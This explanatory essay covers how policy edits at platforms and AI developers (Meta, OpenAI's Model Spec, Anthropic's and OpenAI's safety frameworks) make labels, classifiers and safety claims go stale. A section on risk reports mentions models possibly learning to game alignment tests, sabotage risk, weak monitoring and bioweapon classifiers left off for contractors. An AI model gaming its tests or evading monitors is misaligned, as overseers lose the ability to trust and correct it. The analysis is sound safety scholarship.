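People who rely on a rule can update their work only if they know the rule has changed. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks the text of online services' terms, examined in its *Study* (2026) how YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok disclosed a selection of US policy changes, mostly from August to December 2025. It sorted the changes by the length of notice, the channel used to announce them, and whether users could refuse them.

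Four of the examples were edits to community guidelines. TikTok announced its edit a month ahead, by email, in the app and publicly. The other three platforms gave no advance notice and disclosed the change only in the document itself:

- YouTube took colloidal silver off its list of harmful substances.
- Facebook began to allow the removal of accounts for interacting with content that broke the rules.
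- LinkedIn banned political advertisements.

Facebook, by contrast, gave ten weeks' notice before changing its privacy policy to cover the use of people's conversations with AI. This is a preliminary study of 14 hand-picked examples, so it can't show how often platforms skip notice. It also lists one YouTube change under "30 days or more" although the dates given are 15 days apart. Still, the three unannounced edits show that an outside researcher or a company selling moderation software can't rely on announcements and has to compare the texts.

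### Meta's change of 7 January 2025

Meta changed its hate speech rules and its enforcement methods on the same day. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, compared the old and new texts for Open Terms Archive. Meta renamed the section "hateful conduct". It deleted a statement that hate speech creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion, along with every mention of the offline violence that might follow.

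The new text also let users allege mental illness or abnormality on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, which the old text had banned. Meta removed a passage that had prohibited calling women "household objects or property" or calling transgender and non-binary people "it", according to CNN's *Calling women ‘household objects’ now permitted on Facebook* (2025). Many older protections stayed, including the ban on specific threats.

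Meta also reduced its use of automation. It said its automated systems would concentrate on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud, and that it would act on less severe violations only after a user reported them. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told reporters that this worried him more than the end of the company's fact-checking programme, which had drawn most of the attention. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would no longer proactively look for bullying, harassment and self-harm content.

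Meta gave several reasons. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that governments and established media had pushed for more and more censorship, and argued that wrongly removing even 1% of posts affects millions of people. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, said that people should be able to say on Meta's platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) quotes both men alongside critics of the new text.

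Zuckerberg's argument about errors supports using less automation, but it doesn't justify permitting insults that the old rule banned. Those permissions rest on Kaplan's argument about political debate. The digital rights group EFF welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes, some of which had reportedly censored LGBTQ+ content. But after seeing the new rules, EFF condemned them for loosening restrictions selectively, especially on anti-LGBTQ+ speech.

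The rule text took effect immediately, while the wider changes to moderation were due over the following months. Any label, instruction or classifier that Meta hadn't updated in advance was therefore out of date on the first day.

### What one edit makes stale

The new permission for allegations of mental illness shows how much other work a rule change can require. The steps below are inferred from how moderation systems generally work and may not match what Meta did internally.

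**Reviewer guidance.** Moderators need more detail than the public rule provides, such as whether the permission covers an insult aimed at a named person or only a general claim about a group. Without that detail in their instructions, two moderators can reach opposite decisions on the same post. If the instructions still reflect the old rule, moderators will agree with one another but wrongly remove the post.

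Translators have to convey the limits of a permission as well as its general sense. The English word "abnormality" may have one counterpart that sounds clinical and another that is a slur. If some translations appear late, users and moderators in different languages will work from different rules.

**Training labels.** A post that annotators marked as hateful in 2024 may be acceptable under a revised rule. The number of labels to recheck depends on whether the rule became looser or stricter. Ye and colleagues' main training set contains about 1.35 million English Reddit comments, of which moderators had removed 1.87%. After a rule is loosened, annotators need to recheck only the removed comments, about 25,000. A stricter rule could apply to any of the other 1.32 million. If each label records the clause that the comment broke, annotators checking a loosened rule can also skip removals made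 under other clauses.

A classifier threshold set using the old labels no longer gives the balance of errors that engineers chose. Raising it may not help much. A blunt claim that gay people are mentally ill clearly violated the old rule, so the old classifier probably scores it very high. With a higher threshold, the classifier would first stop removing borderline posts, including some real violations, and would keep removing the newly permitted claim.

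An accuracy figure measures agreement with the labels in force at the time of the test. Quoting it after the platform revises its rules gives a false impression, even if the test was sound.

Suppose a platform removes a post on 6 January and relaxes the rule before the user appeals on 8 January. The reviewer has to know which version of the rule applies, and whether a strike on the account should remain if the post is now acceptable. If reviewers apply the new rule, more appeals will succeed, and the platform may mistake removals that were correct under the old rule for moderation errors.

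Using less automation limits some of this damage, since an outdated classifier can't wrongly remove posts that it no longer scans. It also means that later repairs rely more on examples from user reports, which are a poor sample of abuse. If everyone in a group approves of an abusive post, perhaps nobody will report it.

### How accuracy falls when the labels change

Suppose a classifier that decides whether posts break a rule is 90% accurate on a test set of 10,000 posts. The platform then edits the rule, which reverses the correct label for 8% of the posts. Assume the edit affects 8% of the posts the classifier had judged correctly and 8% of those it had judged wrongly.

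| Verdict under the old rule | Label stays the same | Label reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 9,000 posts | 8,280 still correct | 720 now wrong |
| Wrong: 1,000 posts | 920 still wrong | 80 now correct |

The classifier is now correct on 8,280 + 80 = 8,360 posts, so its accuracy has fallen to 83.6% although the model hasn't changed. Its errors have risen from 1,000 to 1,640. In general, if *a* is the old accuracy and *f* is the share of labels that reverse, the new accuracy is

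*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*f* = *a* − *f*(2*a* − 1).

The same edit reduces accuracy more for a more accurate classifier, because more of its verdicts were correct before the edit. At 99% accuracy, the drop is 7.8 points instead of 6.4. Three successive, independent edits of this kind would reduce the 90% classifier's accuracy to about 74%.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Accuracy would drop to 82% if every reversed label fell on a post the classifier had judged correctly, and rise to 98% if they all fell on its earlier mistakes. Real edits often concern borderline posts, where classifiers already make more mistakes, so the loss may be smaller than the formula predicts. The platform can check this by having the same annotators label a sample of posts under both versions of the rule. Using the same people helps separate the effect of the edit from ordinary disagreement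 between annotators.

Overall accuracy can also hide the damage from a rule edit when violations are rare. In another set of 10,000 posts, 200 break the old rule. A classifier catches 160 of them and wrongly flags 40 harmless posts, for an accuracy of 99.2%. The platform then permits 50 of the 200 posts, including 40 that the classifier flags. Accuracy falls only to 98.9%, but wrongful flags double from 40 to 80, and precision drops from 80% to 60%. A team that watched only accuracy might decide the edit was too small to justify retraining.

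### Responsiveness and instability

Frequent revision can be a sign of good upkeep. A platform that adds a rule soon after a new form of abuse appears protects people whom the old rules did not protect, and a fast-growing community may have no other way to keep order. Moderators also learn from enforcing the rules. Van Koevering and colleagues found that, of the categories they compared, rules about enforcement changed most relative to their number, while rules on civility and staying on topic changed least. That pattern fits communities that agree on their goals and are still working out how to achieve them.

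The argument against frequent revision is that each edit creates work for people who had no part in the decision, often without warning. Revisions that follow bad press may also be meant more to protect the platform's reputation than to reduce any measured harm. If a platform changes a rule again before annotators have relabelled the data for the last edit, its classifier may never match any version of the policy. Careful maintenance can also involve many revisions, so a more useful measure than their number is how long the instructions, labels and tests take to match an edit after it takes effect. Ten small edits, each quickly followed by these updates, could leave less debt than one large edit that takes effect overnight.

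A rule can accumulate maintenance debt even if its text never changes. Its wording may be so general that moderators can change how they interpret it without editing the text, which makes old labels outdated without any visible revision. The text can also fall behind the platform's practice. Chan and colleagues note that leaked reports in September 2019 described TikTok marking some videos so that only their creators could see them, but TikTok's guidelines didn't mention reducing the visibility of posts until December 2020. During those 15 months, anyone who used the published rules to label TikTok's decisions would have had no category for a video that was online but visible only to its creator.

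## AI developers' rules and safety frameworks

AI developers also write rules and keep revising them. A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, describes how a model should act. A usage policy binds customers, for example by forbidding them to use the model to run a political campaign. A frontier safety framework is meant to bind the developer. It lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards each one calls for.

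A developer can move a risk from one kind of document to another. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework and said it would handle the risk through its terms of service, by restricting political campaigning and lobbying and by monitoring for violations after release (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI still had rules about persuasion, but under the framework a model's persuasive ability could no longer delay its release.

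### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI published the Spec in May 2024, rewrote it in February 2025, and then moved the text to a public repository. It also said it would no longer write a blog post about each update, so readers who want the details have to compare versions.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise the later changes in a few lines each. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18. On 18 August 2026 it clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, added a section on being clear about a model's limits, and removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces OpenAI's note on a 29 October 2026 update, which gave clearer guidance on five core values,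 human oversight, memory and personalisation.

The guidance that OpenAI removed in August is a clear example of rules written for weaker models. OpenAI had been selling reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, since September 2024. The old guidance was still useful for part of the next two years, though, because a rule that is out of date for one of a company's models can be current for another. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o, which has no such reasoning step, stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026 and remained available to developers after that.

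The text can also be newer than the model. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026 and changed the Model Spec 40 days later, so it is unlikely to have trained the July release on the August wording. A developer can close such a gap by retraining the model or by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. OpenAI edited the prompt in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Editing the prompt is much cheaper than retraining, but behaviour learned in training may persist. Until the developer does either, a tester who applies the current text will mark as failures some replies that were correct under the text used in training.

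Clauses added after an incident are harder to trace. Suppose a chatbot tells someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the developer adds a rule that the model must refuse all questions about doses. Two years later, a better model could answer these questions safely, but the rule still makes it refuse to answer nurses. OpenAI's filter on the name of the Australian mayor Brian Hood had this fault. Published version histories seldom reveal the fault because they record only edits, so a clause that someone reviewed and kept looks the same as one that nobody has reviewed since it was added.

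### Clauses that contradict one another

Each new clause can conflict with any clause already in the text. A document with 50 clauses has 1,225 pairs (50 × 49 / 2). Adding ten clauses, a 20% increase, raises the number of pairs to 1,770, a 44% increase. Most pairs will never conflict, but an editor is unlikely to check them all.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used a language model to write requests that set two values against each other. The values came from a list of 3,307 that Claude had expressed in real conversations, such as social equity and business effectiveness. One request asked for advice on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. The researchers gave more than 300,000 of these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each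 reply favoured each value. The models diverged significantly on more than 70,000 requests.

Disagreement between companies' models doesn't prove that any company's rules are faulty, since each company writes its own. A test of five OpenAI models, all subject to the same Model Spec, provides stronger evidence. Cases in which these models repeatedly broke the spec were 5 to 13 times as common among the requests that had divided the twelve models most as among other requests. When several models with the same rulebook fail on the same request, the rulebook is a likely cause. The researchers found contradictions in the spec, for example between assuming that a user has good intentions and refusing requests that could lead to harm, as well as passages too vague to settle a case. Three language models acting as judges agreed only moderately on whether a reply complied.

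The requests were designed to force a conflict, so the 70,000 cases are weak evidence of how often ordinary users run into one. The method is more useful for maintenance, because a developer could run the same requests before and after adding a clause and see where its models' responses start to diverge.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's framework has the most complete public history of the three major ones, because each edition includes a log of changes, usually with the reasons for them. The table draws on the log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

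| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a reasoned case for each model; lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six; added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Fixed tests could miss new risks, and the short interval led to rushed work |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
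| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one security standard must stop | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse through jailbreaks was likelier |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separated the company's own plans from its advice to the industry; introduced regular Risk Reports | One developer cannot keep overall risk low alone |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold; redefined the one for novel weapons; gave the company's oversight trust more say over outside review | Readers had found ambiguities, and the weapons threshold did not track the threat well enough |
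| 3.4, July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; let Risk Reports describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | The threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize" |

Anthropic issued four versions of its safety framework in the first 29 months and five in the next four and a half months. Much of the recent editing concerns the AI research threshold, which is meant to identify when AI systems begin to accelerate their own development.

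A threshold like this is easy to apply while models are far below it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with one that referred to AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity, which are very different because twice the research effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

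Version 3.1 settled on progress, and the policy now includes a numerical example. If developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and use it 3 times as efficiently, the effective scale of their models grows 9-fold a year. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of that growth into one, so effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

The July revision dealt with a further case. Suppose AI research would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal. They have doubled the rate of progress, but only to what it was before. Under version 3.4 this doesn't cross the threshold, because Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration and a steady trend may well stay steady. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means the warning would come later. AI would already be responsible for half the progress, and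 if whatever was slowing the research went away, progress could speed up suddenly.

Some early thresholds turned out to be too strict. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy would have required stronger safeguards for models able to copy themselves and survive independently. Version 2.0 made these abilities a checkpoint for further tests instead, because Anthropic had concluded that the level of ability it first had in mind did not need the stronger safeguards.

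### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

In December 2023, OpenAI introduced a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which it described as a living document (OpenAI, 2023). Under the framework, OpenAI rated models from low to critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It promised not to release a model that still rated above medium once safeguards were in place.

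The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, saying it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. It also allowed itself to release high-risk models with suitable safeguards. According to Fortune, it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

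In May 2026 OpenAI added a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal requirements in California and the European Union, some of which oblige developers to review their frameworks. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. But the new document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the category that OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework 13 months earlier. Someone who followed only the Preparedness Framework would not know that OpenAI had returned to the subject.

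A threshold in the 2025 text became relevant sixteen months after OpenAI published it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. As with Anthropic's research threshold, the difficulty was showing that a model was still below the threshold. Developers who wait for proof that a model has crossed it will act late, but if they act on doubt they will sometimes apply safeguards too early.

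Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The second version, in February 2025, added recommended security levels against theft and an approach to models that might deceive their developers. The third, in September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation, drawing on the company's research into how generative AI can manipulate people. OpenAI had removed a similar category five months earlier.

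### Needed correction or weakening

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. This commitment applied regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.0 removed it in February 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an exchange about the change between the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin counted among Anthropic's failings that it had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk, and Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

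Anthropic argues that a careful developer that pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace of development and loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. This argument holds if rivals would continue. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", so the old clause had not failed in practice, and Anthropic removed it before it could constrain the company.

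Version 3.4 still promises a delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model but cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second is when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell whether either applies. A promise that depends on facts about other companies is much harder to enforce than one about Anthropic's own models, so Calvin has the stronger argument on this clause.

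Amodei's argument for flexibility fits other edits better. Version 1.0 required tests with enough margin to cover a sixfold increase in a model's scale. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that margin, and that no one could yet predict it confidently with existing techniques. It also found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had omitted some basic methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. Dropping the sixfold margin removed little protection, because the number had never been reliable, but it also removed a fixed target that outsiders could have used to show that the company had fallen short.

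The exclusion of insiders in May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic gave a specific reason, that the danger came from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, which is more likely after a jailbreak than after a theft. However, it narrowed the standard in the same month that it first released a model under it. Readers can't tell from the text of the change whether Anthropic discovered a flaw in the requirement when it tried to comply or trimmed the requirement to match what it had managed to build.

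OpenAI's decision on persuasion divides people in a similar way. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's reasoning unconvincing and pointed to the old definition of critical risk, which described content able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. A model that could produce such content would seem to be a severe danger. OpenAI could answer that no model was close to doing so, but then the threshold would probably not be triggered, and keeping it would take little work.

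Rewriting a safety framework can also improve its structure but weaken its commitments. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the second version for its clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together and for covering the risk of misaligned models inside the company. But it says the framework isn't much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

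### How the evidence for a safety claim expires

Developers use frameworks to make claims about particular models, and these claims go out of date faster than the frameworks do. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions in pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low".

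Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August rating for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

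The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted parts but did neither. METR's conclusions did not change during the company's checks.

An argument from limited capability weakens with every more capable model. The dates show how quickly this can happen:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report's coverage ended |
|---|---|---|
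| 15 July | Last date the Risk Report covers | 0 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report | 30 |
| 23 September | METR records its observations on a newer model, Mythos 5.2 | 70 |
| 20 October | METR publishes its review of the misalignment section | 97 |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 | 117 |

METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another recent Claude model, on tasks with checkable results. METR had therefore seen a stronger model four weeks before it published its verdict on the July models. The tests covered AI research rather than covert sabotage, so they don't show that the risk of misalignment had risen. But the claim that Mythos 5.2 was too limited to be dangerous would need a new argument.

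METR came closer to disagreeing with another part of the same report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had extensive access to non-public data for this review, whereas the misalignment review was written without such access.

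Developers can also make a safety claim before there is enough evidence to support it. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that its models posed a very low risk of automating research with catastrophic results. The claim rested partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the survey. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had since supported it, as had the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field.

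METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, relied partly on several weeks of deployment without a major incident. Such a record provides limited evidence, and each new model starts without one. If a model completes 10,000 independent sensitive tasks with no sabotage, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, by a standard rule for 95% confidence. At that upper limit, another 100,000 such tasks would produce about 30 incidents. The calculation also assumes that monitors would have noticed sabotage and that the model still behaves as it did before.

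Evidence about safeguards has a different weakness, because a safeguard may not cover what people think it covers. Anthropic runs classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, a gap disclosed in the August report. Any assessment from those eleven months that assumed the classifiers covered every conversation was wrong when it was written.

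Nobody knows how long the evidence will hold, so a fixed expiry date would not solve this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, and notes that a model with good scores on alignment tests may only have learned to game them. Anthropic tried a condition instead in its 2025 pilot report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the report extended its claim to future models within a stated scope, so the claim lapses for any model outside it. If capability sets the scope, someone has to measure whether each new model still falls within it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that such measurements were becoming harder, partly because the strongest models were becoming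 too capable for the tests to measure.

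## Classifiers: how accuracy falls over time

A classifier learns from examples collected up to a certain date, then judges content written later. Temporal degradation is the fall in its accuracy as the time between the training data and the content grows. A new policy can cause a sudden drop, but accuracy also falls when the policy stays the same, because language changes and new events happen.

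### Three changes behind the decline

Let *x* stand for a post and *y* for its correct label, such as "abusive" or "acceptable". P(*x*) describes which posts people write, and P(*y*|*x*) is the probability that a given post deserves a given label. A classifier is an estimate of P(*y*|*x*) based on old examples, and three changes can make the estimate worse:

- People write different posts, so P(*x*) changes. In spring 2020, comments on news sites filled with words such as "lockdown".
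- The same words come to mean something else, so P(*y*|*x*) changes. "Gammon", a kind of ham, became a political insult, an example that Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) give in *Hatevolution*.
- A platform changes the rule that defines the label. This also changes P(*y*|*x*), although people write the same posts and mean the same things by them.

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, call a change in P(*x*) alone "virtual" drift and a change in P(*y*|*x*) "real" drift. Virtual drift can lower accuracy even though every post keeps its correct label, because a classifier estimates P(*y*|*x*) well only for the kinds of post in its training data. New meanings and new rules both cause real drift, but they need different repairs. A new meaning calls for new examples, while a new rule can also make the labels on old examples wrong. Users who reword their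 posts to get past a filter speed up the changes in vocabulary and meaning.

### Why a random split hides the decline

Developers usually test a classifier on examples they held back from training. If they pick these at random, the training and test sets cover the same months, so a classifier tested on comments from May has already been trained on that month's vocabulary. In use, it has to classify comments written after its training data was collected. Developers can imitate this by training on older comments and testing on newer ones.

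Splitting the data by date is less useful for detecting a changed rule. If annotators label the whole collection afterwards under one policy, the same rule applies on both sides of the split. If the labels are moderators' decisions from the time, a stricter rule lowers the measured accuracy, but nobody can separate its effect from that of changing language.

Justen and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on 256,173 comments that readers sent to one of Germany's largest newspapers between November 2018 and June 2020. The newspaper's moderators had rejected 16,850 of them. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from the whole period and another on the same number of comments from before the test months. They scored both with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

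| Test month | F1, trained on the whole period | F1, trained on earlier comments only |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 |
| February 2020 | 0.636 | 0.593 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 |
| All eight months | 0.632 | 0.590 |

The gap was at most about five points through February and at least eight points from March, when the pandemic came to dominate the comments. "Corona" appeared 123 times in the January and February comments and 3,019 times in those from March and April. The classifiers used only the 3,000 most common words and word pairs, so any word outside that list did not affect their output.

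Some of the monthly F1 scores are lower than both the precision and the recall reported with them, which is impossible for a single class. The figures are presumably averages of the scores for accepted and rejected comments. For the classifier trained on earlier comments, average recall fell only from 0.661 in November to 0.605 in June. F1 fell more steeply, but this may partly reflect a different mix of accepted and rejected comments and probably overstates how much the classifier worsened.

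In a second experiment, the researchers split the data into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 on later blocks but little or not at all on earlier ones, perhaps because news vocabulary accumulates and old stories recur.

### Whether newer language models have reduced the problem

A large language model is trained on far more text than the German classifiers were, so few established words are missing from its training data. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models, including GPT-4o, on two kinds of language change. They asked each model to label texts "respectful" or "toxic", without giving it any examples.

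The first experiment used Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 to 0.60. Its training data ran to October 2023, after the last post, so the decline can't be due to posts being newer than the training data. The researchers suggest that models rely too much on older associations between words because their training data contain more evidence for them.

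A change in the test set seems to explain most of the fall. The small model FLAN-T5-small never correctly labelled a post as hateful and appears to have called everything acceptable. A model that does this has an F1 of 2*q*/(1 + *q*) on acceptable posts, where *q* is the share of posts that are acceptable. FLAN-T5-small's score rose from 0.67 to 0.83, so *q* must have risen from about 50% to 71%. When hateful posts become rarer, false alarms make up more of what a model flags, and F1 on hateful posts falls even if the model is as good as before.

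Combining these shares with GPT-4o's scores on both kinds of post gives an estimated recall on hateful posts of about 81% in both 2017 and 2022. The share of acceptable posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 31% to 36%. By the same method, the older FLAN-T5-xl's recall fell from about 74% to 66%.

The second experiment tested new words, using 341 pairs of sentences that differed only in one term, with a recent coinage such as "doomscrolling" replacing an older expression with the same meaning. The label should not change, but six of the 20 models changed it in more than 10% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Bigger models were not reliably more consistent. Google's Perspective API, a toxicity scorer, changed only 2.9% of its labels and had the highest F1, though its results also shift when Google updates it.

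A model's rank on four standard hate speech benchmarks did not predict its rank in either experiment. The correlations ran from −0.31 to 0.19, and every 90% confidence interval included zero. A good score on a fixed benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform well as language changes.

Established words that acquire a hateful meaning are harder to test, because the test needs examples of both senses. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, searched for such words in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. They began with 21,263 entries from existing word lists and ended with 19 words, including "snowflake", "curry" and "ratchet". All 19 kept their harmless sense. Marking "snowflake" as abusive therefore won't fix a classifier, which has to use the surrounding words to tell the two senses apart.

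HALTT is a word list, and the researchers did not measure whether any classifier lost accuracy over time. They used two language models for part of the word selection, and single runs of the two models agreed on only about 5% of words. The old newspapers rarely printed insults, so the method was unlikely to find words that had become less offensive. A team could still use the list as a small maintenance test by giving its classifier literal and insulting uses of each word and checking whether it tells them apart.

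GPT-5, a newer model, scored much lower at detecting hate speech in older Persian tweets than in more recent ones. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) collected 1,000 tweets from each year from 2013 to 2022. GPT-5's F1 was 0.91 on the 2022 tweets and 0.60 on the 2013 tweets. A Llama 3 model trained on hate speech from 2020 to early 2023 scored 0.88 and 0.58 on the same two years. Hateful tweets were rarer in the early years, which again accounts for part of the difference. The early tweets also had a more varied vocabulary.

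Newer models have probably reduced the problem of unfamiliar vocabulary, but these studies can't show how quickly the models themselves go out of date. That would require testing them on posts written well after their training ended. GPT-5 came out in 2025, three years after the last tweet in the Persian data. Among the models in *Hatevolution* with known cutoff dates, only GPT-3.5 Turbo was tested on a full year of later posts, and one year is too short to show a trend.

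### Area under time

A single accuracy figure hides decline, while a long table of monthly scores makes classifiers hard to compare. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed a summary measure called area under time (AUT) for classifiers that detect malicious Android apps. It is the area under the graph of a score over time, divided by the length of the period. With scores *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on for *N* equal periods, the formula is

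AUT = 1/(*N* − 1) × the sum of (*f*ₖ + *f*ₖ₊₁)/2, for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1.

Suppose a classifier has F1 scores of 0.90, 0.82, 0.76 and 0.70 in four successive quarters. The averages of neighbouring scores are 0.86, 0.79 and 0.73. They add up to 2.38, and dividing by 3 gives an AUT of 0.79.

AUT does not show whether a classifier improved or got worse. One that improved from 0.70 to 0.90 through the same scores would also have an AUT of 0.79, so the latest score should appear beside it. Two AUTs are comparable only if they cover the same length of time. The share of harmful items in each period also has to be realistic, because F1 depends on it, as the Reddit posts showed.

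Pendlebury and colleagues applied the measure to 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. In a test that mixed all the dates, the well-known classifier Drebin had an F1 of 0.91. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on the next two years, its AUT was 0.58. A second classifier, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. A neural network had the highest AUT, 0.64, but Drebin beat it in the first few months. The better choice therefore depends on how soon the owner plans to retrain.

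The study also identified a problem with datasets whose abusive posts come from one period and harmless posts from another. A classifier can score well on them by learning to tell the periods apart.

### Repairs and what they cost

Retraining on recent examples is the standard repair, and most of its cost is labelling. Pendlebury and colleagues compared several ways to keep Drebin up to date over the two test years:

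| Repair | Apps labelled | Apps set aside for inspection | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Set aside uncertain verdicts | 0 | 10,283 | 0.72 |
| Label the 1% of apps with the least certain verdicts | 709 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Label the least certain 10% | 7,189 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Label every app and retrain monthly | 71,988 | 0 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave more than half the benefit of labelling them all. The researchers cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. At that rate, 709 labels take nine days and 71,988 take about 900.

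An outdated classifier can be confidently wrong, as in the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, and a team that labels only the least certain cases will miss these errors. The team should label some randomly chosen posts as well. A random sample also gives an unbiased estimate of current accuracy, which a sample of difficult cases can't provide.

A fixed retraining schedule is easy to plan but doesn't adjust to events. After the pandemic was declared in March 2020, a classifier retrained every January would have kept its old vocabulary for the rest of the year. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the Android study, adds that classifiers may perform unevenly over time even with retraining.

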